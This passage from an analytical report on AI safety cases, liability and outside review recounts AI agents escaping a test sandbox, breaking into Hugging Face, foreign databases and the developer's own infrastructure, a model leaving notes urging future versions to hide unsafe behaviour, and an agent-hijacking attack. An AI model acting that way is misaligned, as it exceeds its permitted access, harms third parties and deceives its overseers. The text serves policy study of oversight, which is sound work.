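Neither law requires a safety case. A developer could comply by reporting that its model stayed below the company's threshold for biological weapons, without showing why a model below that threshold is safe.

Disclosure duties may also be vulnerable in court. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, says that another California law violates its right to free speech by making developers summarise their training data. In March, a judge refused to block that law while the case continues because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). xAI has appealed, and IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* warns that the case could still weaken transparency laws across the country.

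### When a false statement becomes deception

Like the Illinois Act, SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Older consumer law is broader. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning it would probably affect their choices. A company must also have a reasonable basis for any objective claim about its product before making it. For a claim such as "this model can't help anyone build a weapon", a safety case would be the natural basis.

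The FTC can most easily take action over false claims about what a company does. If a developer announces that it monitors every agent during testing, but its records show that it switched monitoring off in a third of the tests, the FTC only has to compare the two. A statement like "We believe the remaining risk is acceptable" is much harder to challenge because it's partly an opinion. A developer that publishes a bad argument without hiding its gaps may not have deceived anyone.

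Materiality is another difficulty. Someone who pays for a chatbot to help with homework may not care how its maker contains experimental models, even though the people a failed experiment could harm care a great deal. The FTC also generally can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It usually obtains an order first and seeks fines if the company breaks it. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic disclosed receiving an FTC investigative demand, though a demand for information is not an accusation.

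### California's suit against OpenAI

The most important test of this approach so far is a lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. He sued the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 unnamed defendants, whom he can identify later.

OpenAI itself announced that its agents escaped a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face. After the attack, it also admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

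The rest is allegation. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* claims that:

- OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, which made the attack "entirely foreseeable".
- It deliberately left out or removed safeguards during training and experiments, while assuring the public that it ran those sessions under strict control.
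- In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems. It noticed its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.
- It broke its own internal policies and pressed on with tests despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak.
- Its agents also attacked or entered code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases holding health information, and gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.
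- It answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

The complaint also says that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta has called these "80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the company reported these cases itself and that nobody has separately confirmed 80 cyberattacks. NPR also reports an allegation that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety.

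Bonta is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, not for negligence. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state says OpenAI misled people about its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. Public nuisance covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm to businesses, public bodies and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

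Nuisance law has had mixed results against large industries. California courts used it to require former lead paint manufacturers to help pay for removing the hazard from homes, while Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused in 2021 to apply it to Johnson & Johnson's marketing of opioids. Experiments with concealed dangers are arguably a better fit than either, since they aren't products the public chose to buy. But a court may hesitate to call a whole method of research a nuisance.

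Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and end the nuisance, return money or property it gained unfairly, and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. He also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation, though the orders probably matter more. If the court counted 80 violations by each of two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted every misleading statement that reached a customer, the total could be very large.

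OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports the company has published, its stronger safeguards, and a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI has engaged constructively with Bonta's office, which is hard to reconcile with the allegation of stonewalling. OpenAI made these claims in a press statement and has not yet tested them as a defence in court.

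Six days after suing OpenAI, Bonta repeated in a newsletter that the company had "disregarded red flags", according to *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (The News International, 23 November 2026). The report mentions no later filing by either side, and there is no sign of a ruling on whether OpenAI broke the law.

The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute but not SB 53, and its introduction mentions neither SB 53 nor any safety case. The opening allegations rest on OpenAI's public assurances and internal policies. The unfair competition claim could still draw on SB 53, because a business practice counts as "unlawful" if it breaks another law. OpenAI published its guidelines on safety cases for training only in September, two months after the attack. If it had written a safety case for the July test, Bonta would presumably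 have wanted that document before any other, since it would show what the company believed about its sandbox and why.

Like California, Florida has taken action, suing OpenAI and its chief executive in June over ChatGPT. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state's claims include negligence and strict liability (responsibility without proof of carelessness). In November, four non-profits brought their own unfair competition case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, seeking court orders against all five.

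### Damages beyond a company's means

Liability can't cost a company more than it is worth. Suppose a release has a one in a thousand chance of doing $10 trillion of harm, for an expected harm of $10 billion. If the developer is worth $1 trillion, roughly what investors expected of Anthropic according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, its expected liability is at most $1 billion. A $3 billion safeguard that eliminated this risk would be well worth it for the public, but the company would expect to lose money by paying for it.

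Supporters of liability often reply that the law could require insurance. The developer would pay for the risk every year, and the insurer would want to read the safety case before setting the price. Unlike an auditor, the insurer would lose its own money if the safety case proved wrong. This is a very good answer for accidents of moderate size.

A catastrophic AI incident may be too large for any single insurer, and potentially even the whole industry, to cover, according to Anthropic's IPO filing, quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Insurers are also moving away from smaller AI risks. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Some new AI-specific policies exclude "black-box" systems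 that the customer can't explain, which on a strict reading would rule out every frontier model.

American nuclear operators, who face a similar problem, must buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a major accident. Together these provide roughly $16 billion, and the law caps operators' liability at about that amount. But operators also need a licence before they can run a reactor, so the example supports insurance as an addition to permissioning more than as a substitute.

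Courts could instead make developers pay for near misses. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed punitive damages in smaller cases where a company nearly caused a catastrophe it could never have paid for. But the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely exceed a single-digit multiple of the compensation. If an escaped agent did $1 million of damage and might have done $1 billion, a punitive award of $9 million, nine times the compensation, would fall far short.

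A court order to change a practice avoids this problem, because it doesn't depend on what the company can pay. California's suit shows how a relatively small incident can support a request for such an order before anything worse happens. To write a good order, though, the judge would have to decide how a frontier developer should contain and monitor its agents. If the order required OpenAI to justify each risky experiment to a court-appointed monitor beforehand, a judge with no technical staff would in effect be running a permissioning system for one company.

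### Harm that nobody can trace to a decision

A man who makes a pathogen might spend a year consulting three companies' models and some textbooks, then die or delete his records. His victims would struggle to show which model made a difference, let alone which decision by its developer did.

Courts have relaxed the rules before when a victim couldn't show which defendant caused the harm. When two hunters carelessly fired towards a third and nobody could tell whose shot hit him, California's Supreme Court held in 1948 that each had to prove the shot wasn't his. In 1980 it let women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken sue several manufacturers, with each liable according to its share of the market. These rules work best when all the defendants did the same thing wrong, so they fit poorly when only one of three developers had weak safeguards.

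A public nuisance claim requires less proof, since the state can challenge a dangerous practice without tying it to each victim's injury. Attacks by a developer's own agents should also be easier to trace than misuse by customers, because the developer controls the systems the agents ran on. But if Bonta is right that OpenAI learned of its own agents' attack from Hugging Face, tracing it depended on the victim being good at computer security, and a small clinic might never have worked out who had broken in.

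### Safety cases drafted by lawyers

If plaintiffs can use a safety case in court, the company's lawyers will want to edit it. They may remove dissenting estimates, change "the monitoring missed nine attacks" to "opportunities for improvement exist", or route frank discussion through the legal department and claim privilege. These changes would reduce the company's legal risk but leave the document nearly useless for deciding whether to release the model.

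This worry is well founded. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes a 2015 remark by Sam Altman about the end of the world and Anthropic's own warning about insurance. Executives who see their candid statements quoted in a lawsuit may become less candid. OpenAI's dissent reports would be even stronger evidence for plaintiffs.

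A vague safety case can also hurt a developer in court, because leaving out evidence of weaknesses removes much of the evidence that the developer took care. A court could still learn what the developer knew from its logs, emails and employees. Calling a document privileged doesn't protect it if the company wrote it mainly to run its business. Courts also generally refuse to treat repairs made after an accident as proof of negligence, which reduces the legal risk of correcting a safety case once it has failed.

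A legislature could go further by barring plaintiffs from using a dissent report to prove negligence, while still letting them use the test results and the final decision. American law already gives similar protection to some hospital reports about medical errors. Plaintiffs would lose some of their best evidence, and a company might try to hide awkward facts in the protected report, so the protection should cover opinions and never the underlying data.

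## Whether outsiders can tell a sound safety case from a weak one

Three of the four positions depend on someone noticing that a safety case is bad before the developer acts on it. A company's chosen assessor, a licensed private reviewer and a public regulator would have very different powers, but each would be reading an argument written by people who know the model better. Courts can find faults more easily because a lawsuit usually follows an incident, and they can work backwards from it. If reviewers miss most serious faults, giving them a licence or a veto won't achieve much.

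### Evidence from other industries

The best-known critic of safety cases is probably Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT. Buhl and colleagues list her 2011 work among several warnings that safety cases can create false confidence, because an adequate one is very hard to write and hard to review well. She worries particularly about confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. An engineer assigned to argue that a system is safe will collect reasons to think so, and may do this honestly and thoroughly without ever looking for a possible accident that would disprove the argument. Leveson would prefer that engineers try to show that the system is unsafe.

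The same bias can affect the reviewer. Suppose a developer argues that its model can't help an amateur make a pathogen, and supports this with three claims about gaps in the model's knowledge. The reviewer checks the tests behind each claim and finds them sound. But amateurs could pair the model with a specialised biology program that supplies the missing knowledge. The safety case doesn't mention such programs, so the reviewer may overlook them.

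Presuming that a system is unsafe is supposed to prevent this, but it only works if somebody seriously tries to break the argument. Otherwise people can slip back into assuming that the system is safe. An official review found that people had done so with Britain's Nimrod aircraft.

Ibrahim Habli and others noted in 2021 that the empirical evidence on safety cases is thin, and accident records add to it very slowly. If a safety case regime cut major accidents on oil platforms from one every 25 years to one every 50, an observer would need most of a century to see the difference, and even then couldn't rule out luck.

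The favourable evidence is mostly practitioners' opinions, which Rinehart and others reported in 2017. These opinions have some value because people who write and read safety cases see the faults the work uncovers. But many of them make a living from that work, and they can't know how many faults everyone missed.

Researchers could test reviewers without waiting for disasters by planting known errors in realistic safety cases and counting how many the reviewers find. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans. No such test seems to have been published for frontier AI, though it would cost little compared with almost anything else a frontier developer does.

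### What one reviewer would let through

Even a fairly good reviewer could let through a worrying number of deficient cases. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 out of every 100 safety cases are deficient, and that a reviewer catches 60% of those but also rejects 10% of the sound ones. The reviewer would then accept 8 deficient cases and 72 sound ones, so 10% of the accepted cases would be deficient.

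A second reviewer could check everything that the first one accepted. How much this helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes:

| | Deficient cases accepted | Sound cases accepted | Deficient share of accepted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| One reviewer | 8 | 72 | 10% |
| Two reviewers with independent errors | 3.2 | 64.8 | About 5% |
| Two reviewers with partly shared errors | 5.6 | 64.8 | About 8% |
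| Two reviewers with identical errors | 8 | 72 | 10% |

If the two reviewers' errors are independent, the second reviewer catches 60% of the 8 deficient cases that the first accepted, which leaves 3.2 on average. If their errors are identical, the second reviewer also accepts all 8. The row for partly shared errors assumes that the second reviewer catches 30% of the deficient cases the first one missed.

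Real reviewers would probably share many errors, because they would read the same documents, come from the same few organisations, and perhaps use the same AI tools. A second reviewer is therefore more useful with different evidence than with the same documents. For example, rerunning a test might reveal that the developer misreported the result, which rereading the documents would not.

Adding a second reviewer would also increase the number of sound cases rejected, from 8 of the 80 to about 15 if the reviewers' errors are independent. Even with a single reviewer, 8 of the 20 rejections are mistakes, so a developer who disputes a rejection would be right 40% of the time.

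Nobody knows how often outside reviewers can tell a sound frontier safety case from a weak one. Outside reviews at Anthropic and OpenAI show some of the factors that affect how likely a reviewer is to find a fault.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In October 2025 Anthropic published something close to a safety case, along with an internal review and an outside one. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed sabotage risk, the danger that a model acts on its own, against its developer's wishes, in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. It concluded that the risk from the company's deployed models was very low but not fully negligible.

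The outside review was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of its report, along with other material. METR broadly agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk but disputed parts of the reasoning. It also said it had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review.

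A review on those terms tests the reasoning much better than it tests the facts. If Anthropic had argued that a model was safe because monitoring covered 90% of its internal use, METR could have asked about the other 10%, but it might never have found out if the true figure had been 50%.

METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. It read a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version of the report, and it received answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026). Anthropic sent a revised report on 3 March, and METR published reviews of both versions, with an appendix on how the two reviews differed. In May, METR published an original and an updated review of Anthropic's argument about the risks of AI automating research and development.

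The revisions are encouraging, since a reviewer who sees a draft can get a weak argument improved instead of only complaining about it afterwards. But a reviewer who has helped improve an argument may become attached to it. Publishing both reviews is a good safeguard because readers can see what changed. Still, these reviews show only that METR can find some faults, not what share of them it finds.

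In November 2026 METR, an outside assessor, reported on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of its own models. The report raised concern about how close the leading companies are to AI that can build more powerful AI by itself, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

How freely METR can publish depends on each agreement. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined risks from several developers' internal use of AI, and METR did not need the companies' approval to publish it. METR called this a real improvement on earlier terms, but said the pilot behind the report was not designed to provide robust accountability. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement in June, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post before publication.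 Readers of a post approved this way can't easily tell whether a clean result is due to editing.

### Six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI invited researchers Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to its San Francisco offices. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, the three could read the agents' logs only on the premises and could study only the week of the attack, although the agents had been breaking into systems for two months. OpenAI first offered them two days, starting on 29 July, then asked them back twice, for a total of six days.

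The result was METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a 91-page report and the fullest account of the incident at the time. OpenAI's own 38-page report covered the entire two months, but in less depth.

Cotra said the team's view of the incident changed substantially over the six days. They worked out how the agents had organised themselves only on the last day. If OpenAI had held them to the original two days, they would have published a materially different account and probably wouldn't have known what was missing from it. That is a good reason to distrust any review with a short fixed deadline, including a favourable one.

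OpenAI eventually gave the researchers over 1,000 extremely long transcripts, far more than they could read, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk found its analysis very credulous, since the rogue agents' own reasoning often swayed it. Greenblatt complained that the AI agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

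The three researchers did not notice GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis, but were not confident they would have caught a lie. Greenblatt had no strong reason to suspect sabotage this time, but expects that future investigators will have one.

An AI used to investigate an incident may make the same errors as the model that caused it. If a model accepts an excuse for breaking into a server, it may well accept the same excuse when it reads the logs. Investigators could reduce this risk by using models from several developers and reading a random sample of transcripts themselves. But different developers' models may also share weaknesses, and people can't read enough transcripts to replace the AI.

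OpenAI chose the week that the three researchers could examine closely, and that choice of scope mattered as much as the shortage of time. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, said the investigation covered only a small part of the incident, and arguably not the most important part. He thought the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure probably revealed more about how serious the incident was.

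METR and Redwood also each sent a researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August to examine how it monitors its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, but worked under escort and on OpenAI's devices. OpenAI says it has since fixed the vulnerabilities they found that affected its production safeguards, but neither METR nor Redwood has verified this.

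OpenAI received a 61-page report on the exercise, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. Skilled outsiders can evidently find real faults when they can read the code, but most people outside the company will learn very little about those faults.

A safety case for the July tests would presumably have included the claim that the sandbox and the monitoring worked. Both visits produced evidence against that claim, though neither was a safety case review.

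### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded assessors, outsiders who work inside a developer for a period. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies described the assessors' access as similar to an employee's.

Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models scheme against their developers, argued for this a few weeks later in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's controls and procedures as much as on the model. And a model may recognise that it is being tested, which makes its behaviour in the test a poorer guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

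Suppose a safety case claims that monitors cover every agent inside the company. A visiting reviewer can ask for the list of monitored systems and check that it looks complete, but has to know what to ask for. Someone with an employee's access can search the code for agents missing from the list, or happen to see a conversation in which an engineer complains that the monitor keeps crashing.

OpenAI published its priorities and principles for outside assessors ten days after Altman's promise. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), the principles include giving the company time to fix a finding before the assessor publishes it. The delay makes good sense for a security flaw, which criminals could exploit before it is fixed, but much less sense for a bad argument in a safety case, since an error in reasoning doesn't give an attacker a way in.

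### What OpenAI agreed to in November

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with four organisations. They include Transluce, a non-profit research lab, and Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works.

| Assessor | What it examines | Time and access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models and training checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff |
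| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety-case documentation |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Internal models and systems, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make safety improvements |

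Apollo's task is the closest to reviewing a safety argument. OpenAI asked it to assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. The claim about detection supports the one about internal use, because finding no attempts means little if they would have gone unnoticed.

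It is still unclear whether outsiders can tell a sound safety case from a weak one. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that during training GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes advising future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Even if all four claims are true, a criminal could still misuse an obedient model, so a full safety case would have to cover misuse too.

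Transluce's agreement includes safety-case documents, so Transluce may be able to compare OpenAI's claims with the tests behind them. That evidence will be difficult to judge because OpenAI relies on limited tests and hopes that the results carry over to situations it hasn't tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can test a model in every situation.

OpenAI compared tests with real use for models that often reason about what a test is looking for. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one might fear. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use. The tests therefore seem useful for ranking models, but a ranking can't show that a particular model is safe enough, as a safety case must.

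The four assessments cover different subjects, so they don't give OpenAI four chances to catch the same fault. If METR misses a problem in OpenAI's largest training run, Transluce is unlikely to find it while reviewing test design. A fault in the safeguards against cyber misuse might fall outside all four.

### Talking to staff and publishing the results

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the team's right to explain its working conditions publicly as essential. Under those conditions, OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

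Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo has to find the gap in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it before publishing it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so publicly and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Because OpenAI will probably learn of the conversation, an employee with something awkward to report may stay silent.

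OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce has editorial control of its report under similar terms, but its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says it is not allowed to publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI. This is a serious gap, because the Hugging Face attack began with agents in internal testing, and the public has no other way to learn much about models at that stage.

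Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, the board committee that can delay an OpenAI launch, and can take disputes over access or redactions to it. This is probably the best feature of the agreement. A secret finding is of little use to the public, but it can still protect people if it reaches someone able and willing to act on it. Transluce will also report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, so readers will know roughly where it couldn't look.

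### Whether the agreements keep the promise

The assessments give outsiders far less access than employees have, and Transluce acknowledges this about its own assessment. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI sets different terms for each assessor and has the final say on much of what they investigate.

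METR proposed a broad survey of misalignment that included internal incidents, but its first assessment covers only one training run, within which it can set its own priorities. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, adds that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. He still welcomes the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily and he considers the assessors credible.

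OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. OpenAI has preliminarily agreed to a broader monitoring assessment with METR. It also plans a follow-up of about eight weeks with Transluce in early 2027 to examine how test results inform release decisions.

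The critics are right that OpenAI has not so far kept the promise Altman made in September. OpenAI has a fair reason for caution, because an assessor with unrestricted access could take valuable secrets to a rival, but that risk was just as obvious when he made the promise. In 2027 OpenAI will either widen the terms of the pilots or repeat them, which should make it clearer whether they are a step towards keeping it.

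OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers made the critics more suspicious. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Another, Mikita Balesni, said that in his last week he saw outside assessors bargaining for small improvements in access, and that no colleague could explain why they had to after Altman's promise. All three regard the November agreements as a retreat.

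According to Mowshowitz, the ostensible reason for the dismissals was improper sharing of information during an outside collaboration on safety. He leaves open whether OpenAI was justified. A company must be able to discipline staff who give away secrets, even for good motives, and former employees may resent how they were treated. But their criticism of the agreements doesn't depend on why they lost their jobs, because anyone can check it by comparing the published terms with Altman's promise.

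Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they could weaken the assessments. An engineer on the approved list now knows that three colleagues lost their jobs over dealings with outsiders, and may answer Apollo's questions accurately but volunteer nothing. Apollo would then miss what is often the most useful part of an interview.

### Who pays the assessors

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to their models and free use of them, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Transluce is also working without payment, while OpenAI supplies computing, devices and desks. Working unpaid largely removes the incentive that worries critics of paid auditors, which is to be lenient in order to keep a client.

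Goodfire's position is less clear. Mowshowitz thinks its work looks a lot like contracting for OpenAI, since its findings are mainly for the company's own researchers. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire is presumably not desperate to please OpenAI, but it is still awkward for an independent reviewer to assess a company that might buy it later.

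An unpaid assessor still needs the company's permission to do its job. In METR's list of model assessments up to September 2026, the ones it did without company involvement were of models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that publish their models for anyone to download. It assessed the leading American models in partnership with the companies that made them. METR wrote in a footnote to its report on the Hugging Face attack that its work depends on "strong working relationships with companies".

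An unpaid assessor that relies on a developer for access has a reason to be tactful. If METR published something that OpenAI thought unfair, METR would lose no fee, but it might not get access again. Remedies designed for paid auditors, such as pooled fees, don't solve this problem. A legal right of access would, because a developer could no longer punish a harsh report by refusing the next visit.

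### What governments can check for themselves

Government testers depend less on a company's goodwill for their income, and they have shown skill. In July 2025 CAISI, the American testing centre, examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that could operate a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the team found two new security flaws and at first thought them useless to an attacker. After further analysis, the team combined the flaws with a trick that hijacks the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. It would have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites.

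CAISI would have dismissed a serious weakness if it had stopped at its first conclusion. This is good evidence that government experts can find flaws that a leading developer has missed, though OpenAI chose to publicise the episode. Finding a flaw in a product is also easier than judging an entire safety argument.

The number of outside reviewers is a bigger worry than their skill. In 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute had roughly 100 technical staff. The EU's AI Office had about 125 people in total, many of them lawyers and policy officials with other duties under the AI Act, and CAISI was much smaller than either. These figures have probably changed since.

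Apollo's pilot allows a rough estimate of how many people a regulator would need. Six people for four months is two person-years, and that covers four claims about one kind of risk. If five developers each submitted four major safety cases a year, and each case took that much work, a regulator would need about 40 specialists for the risk of subversion alone, and more for biology and cyberattacks.

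Britain could perhaps manage this if its institute gave up much of its research. The AI Office would struggle, and CAISI could not do it without growing well beyond its 2025 size. Reviewers could save time by sampling, as British nuclear inspectors do, and by focusing on what has changed since the last model. Governments could also appoint outside experts, but many of the best candidates work at METR, Apollo and the few similar groups that developers already use, so their second opinion would not be properly independent.

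## When in a model's life review should happen

Qualified reviewers are scarce, so it matters when they do their work. They could review a safety case before a large training run, during the run, before the developer's own staff use the model, before release, or after release. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, companies' safety policies typically schedule evaluations during training, before deployment and after it. Most legal duties, however, begin at release.

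### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks when the agents broke out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four unnamed services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). No customers were involved.

A review before release would probably not have prevented this. One of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, came from a family that the US government had tested and cleared for general release earlier that month. Testers who wanted to know what the public could do with GPT-5.6 had little reason to inspect the sandbox OpenAI used for its own experiments.

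To find out whether a model can attack well-defended computers, a developer has to let it try, with real tools and sometimes with its safeguards off. The results then go into the safety case for release. But the test itself can do damage, so the developer needs a separate safety case for running it, and has to write that one before it has the results.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) had argued the year before that auditing should begin at the earliest stages of development, because a model could escape its developer's control or be stolen before it went on sale. The July attack is good evidence for the risk of escape.

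### Before and during training

Before a large training run, a reviewer can look at the plan, the data, the security of the data centre, the sandbox where the model will practise tasks, and the previous model's test results. The new model can't hurt anyone because it doesn't exist yet. Delay is also fairly cheap, because a developer that knows about the review in advance can use most of its reserved chips for something else. If 100,000 chips reserved at $2 an hour each sat idle for 30 days, the delay would cost $144 million.

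During training, the developer saves copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, which a reviewer can test. The danger depends on the kind of training. While a model is only learning to predict text, it has no tools, and the main worry is theft. In reinforcement learning, it acts as an agent, running code and trying whatever earns a reward, and those actions can do damage. Pausing training wastes computing time, but the developer can resume from the last checkpoint.

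OpenAI's response to the July attack shows how a company can pause only some of its work. It stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing any work that involved running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It later opened a more limited route for running code and assessed workloads individually before letting them resume, Help Net Security reports.

OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September, which call for safety documentation before a frontier run of reinforcement learning continues, would make review a regular part of training. As 卜 describes it, the documentation covers three things: how the training discourages bad behaviour, how the sandbox contains the model, and how monitors watch it. The Indian Express gives some of the detail:

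- People and AI agents check the training data, and graders penalise models that try to cheat the test environment.
- The company attacks its own sandbox with checkpoints from the run, to find the gaps before the model does.
- It stores agents' transcripts so that nobody, including an agent, can alter them afterwards.
- It tracks how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and sets a level at which this blocks further progress.

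If somebody finds a flaw that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security hole, the company must start its plan for pausing every affected run. This is probably the best idea in the guidelines, because it requires a team to keep thinking about the safety case after approval.

The guidelines give outsiders a small role. The safety case must be open to internal oversight bodies, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, and auditors must get enough access to verify its claims. But senior leaders hold the power to stop a run, so OpenAI could continue one even after an auditor found a serious error.

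In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz proposes adding vetoes for the board and for technical staff, so that no single level of management makes the decision alone. He thinks the list is well worth following, but doubts it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model.

### Before the developer's own staff use the model

The process OpenAI described on 18 November has one safety review between research and internal deployment, and another before release. In research, OpenAI relies heavily on the sandbox, because it can't yet count on its models to behave well. Once a model is deployed internally, employees can let it use the wider internet, Slack, and the company's code and internal infrastructure, according to IThome.

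A safety case for the research stage therefore stops applying once the model leaves that stage. Suppose the developer argues that a model can't leak secrets because it has no internet access. Once an engineer connects the model to Slack and a web browser, that argument no longer holds, and the developer has to show instead that the model won't leak secrets or that a monitor would stop it.

By this point the reviewer has a trained model and a full set of sandbox tests. The possible harm is also greater, since a model with access to the code could plant a hidden flaw or weaken the monitors that watch other models. Kierans and colleagues also cite the concern that companies may use their best systems internally for long periods, with broad permissions, while regulators see nothing.

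Delaying internal deployment mostly burdens the developer, whose staff have to keep working with the older model, while the public loses little in the short run. That makes internal deployment a good stage for strict review, yet outsiders currently have the least say there. OpenAI's November agreements with outside assessors do cover training and internal use, but the company describes them as "complementing our safety cases" in a passage quoted by thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. That falls well short of requiring OpenAI to hold back a model until the assessors report their findings.

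### Before release

The evidence is best just before release, when the reviewer can test the final model with the safeguards that will apply to customers and read records of how it behaved while staff used it. Release also adds a danger, because anyone with an account can then try to misuse the model.

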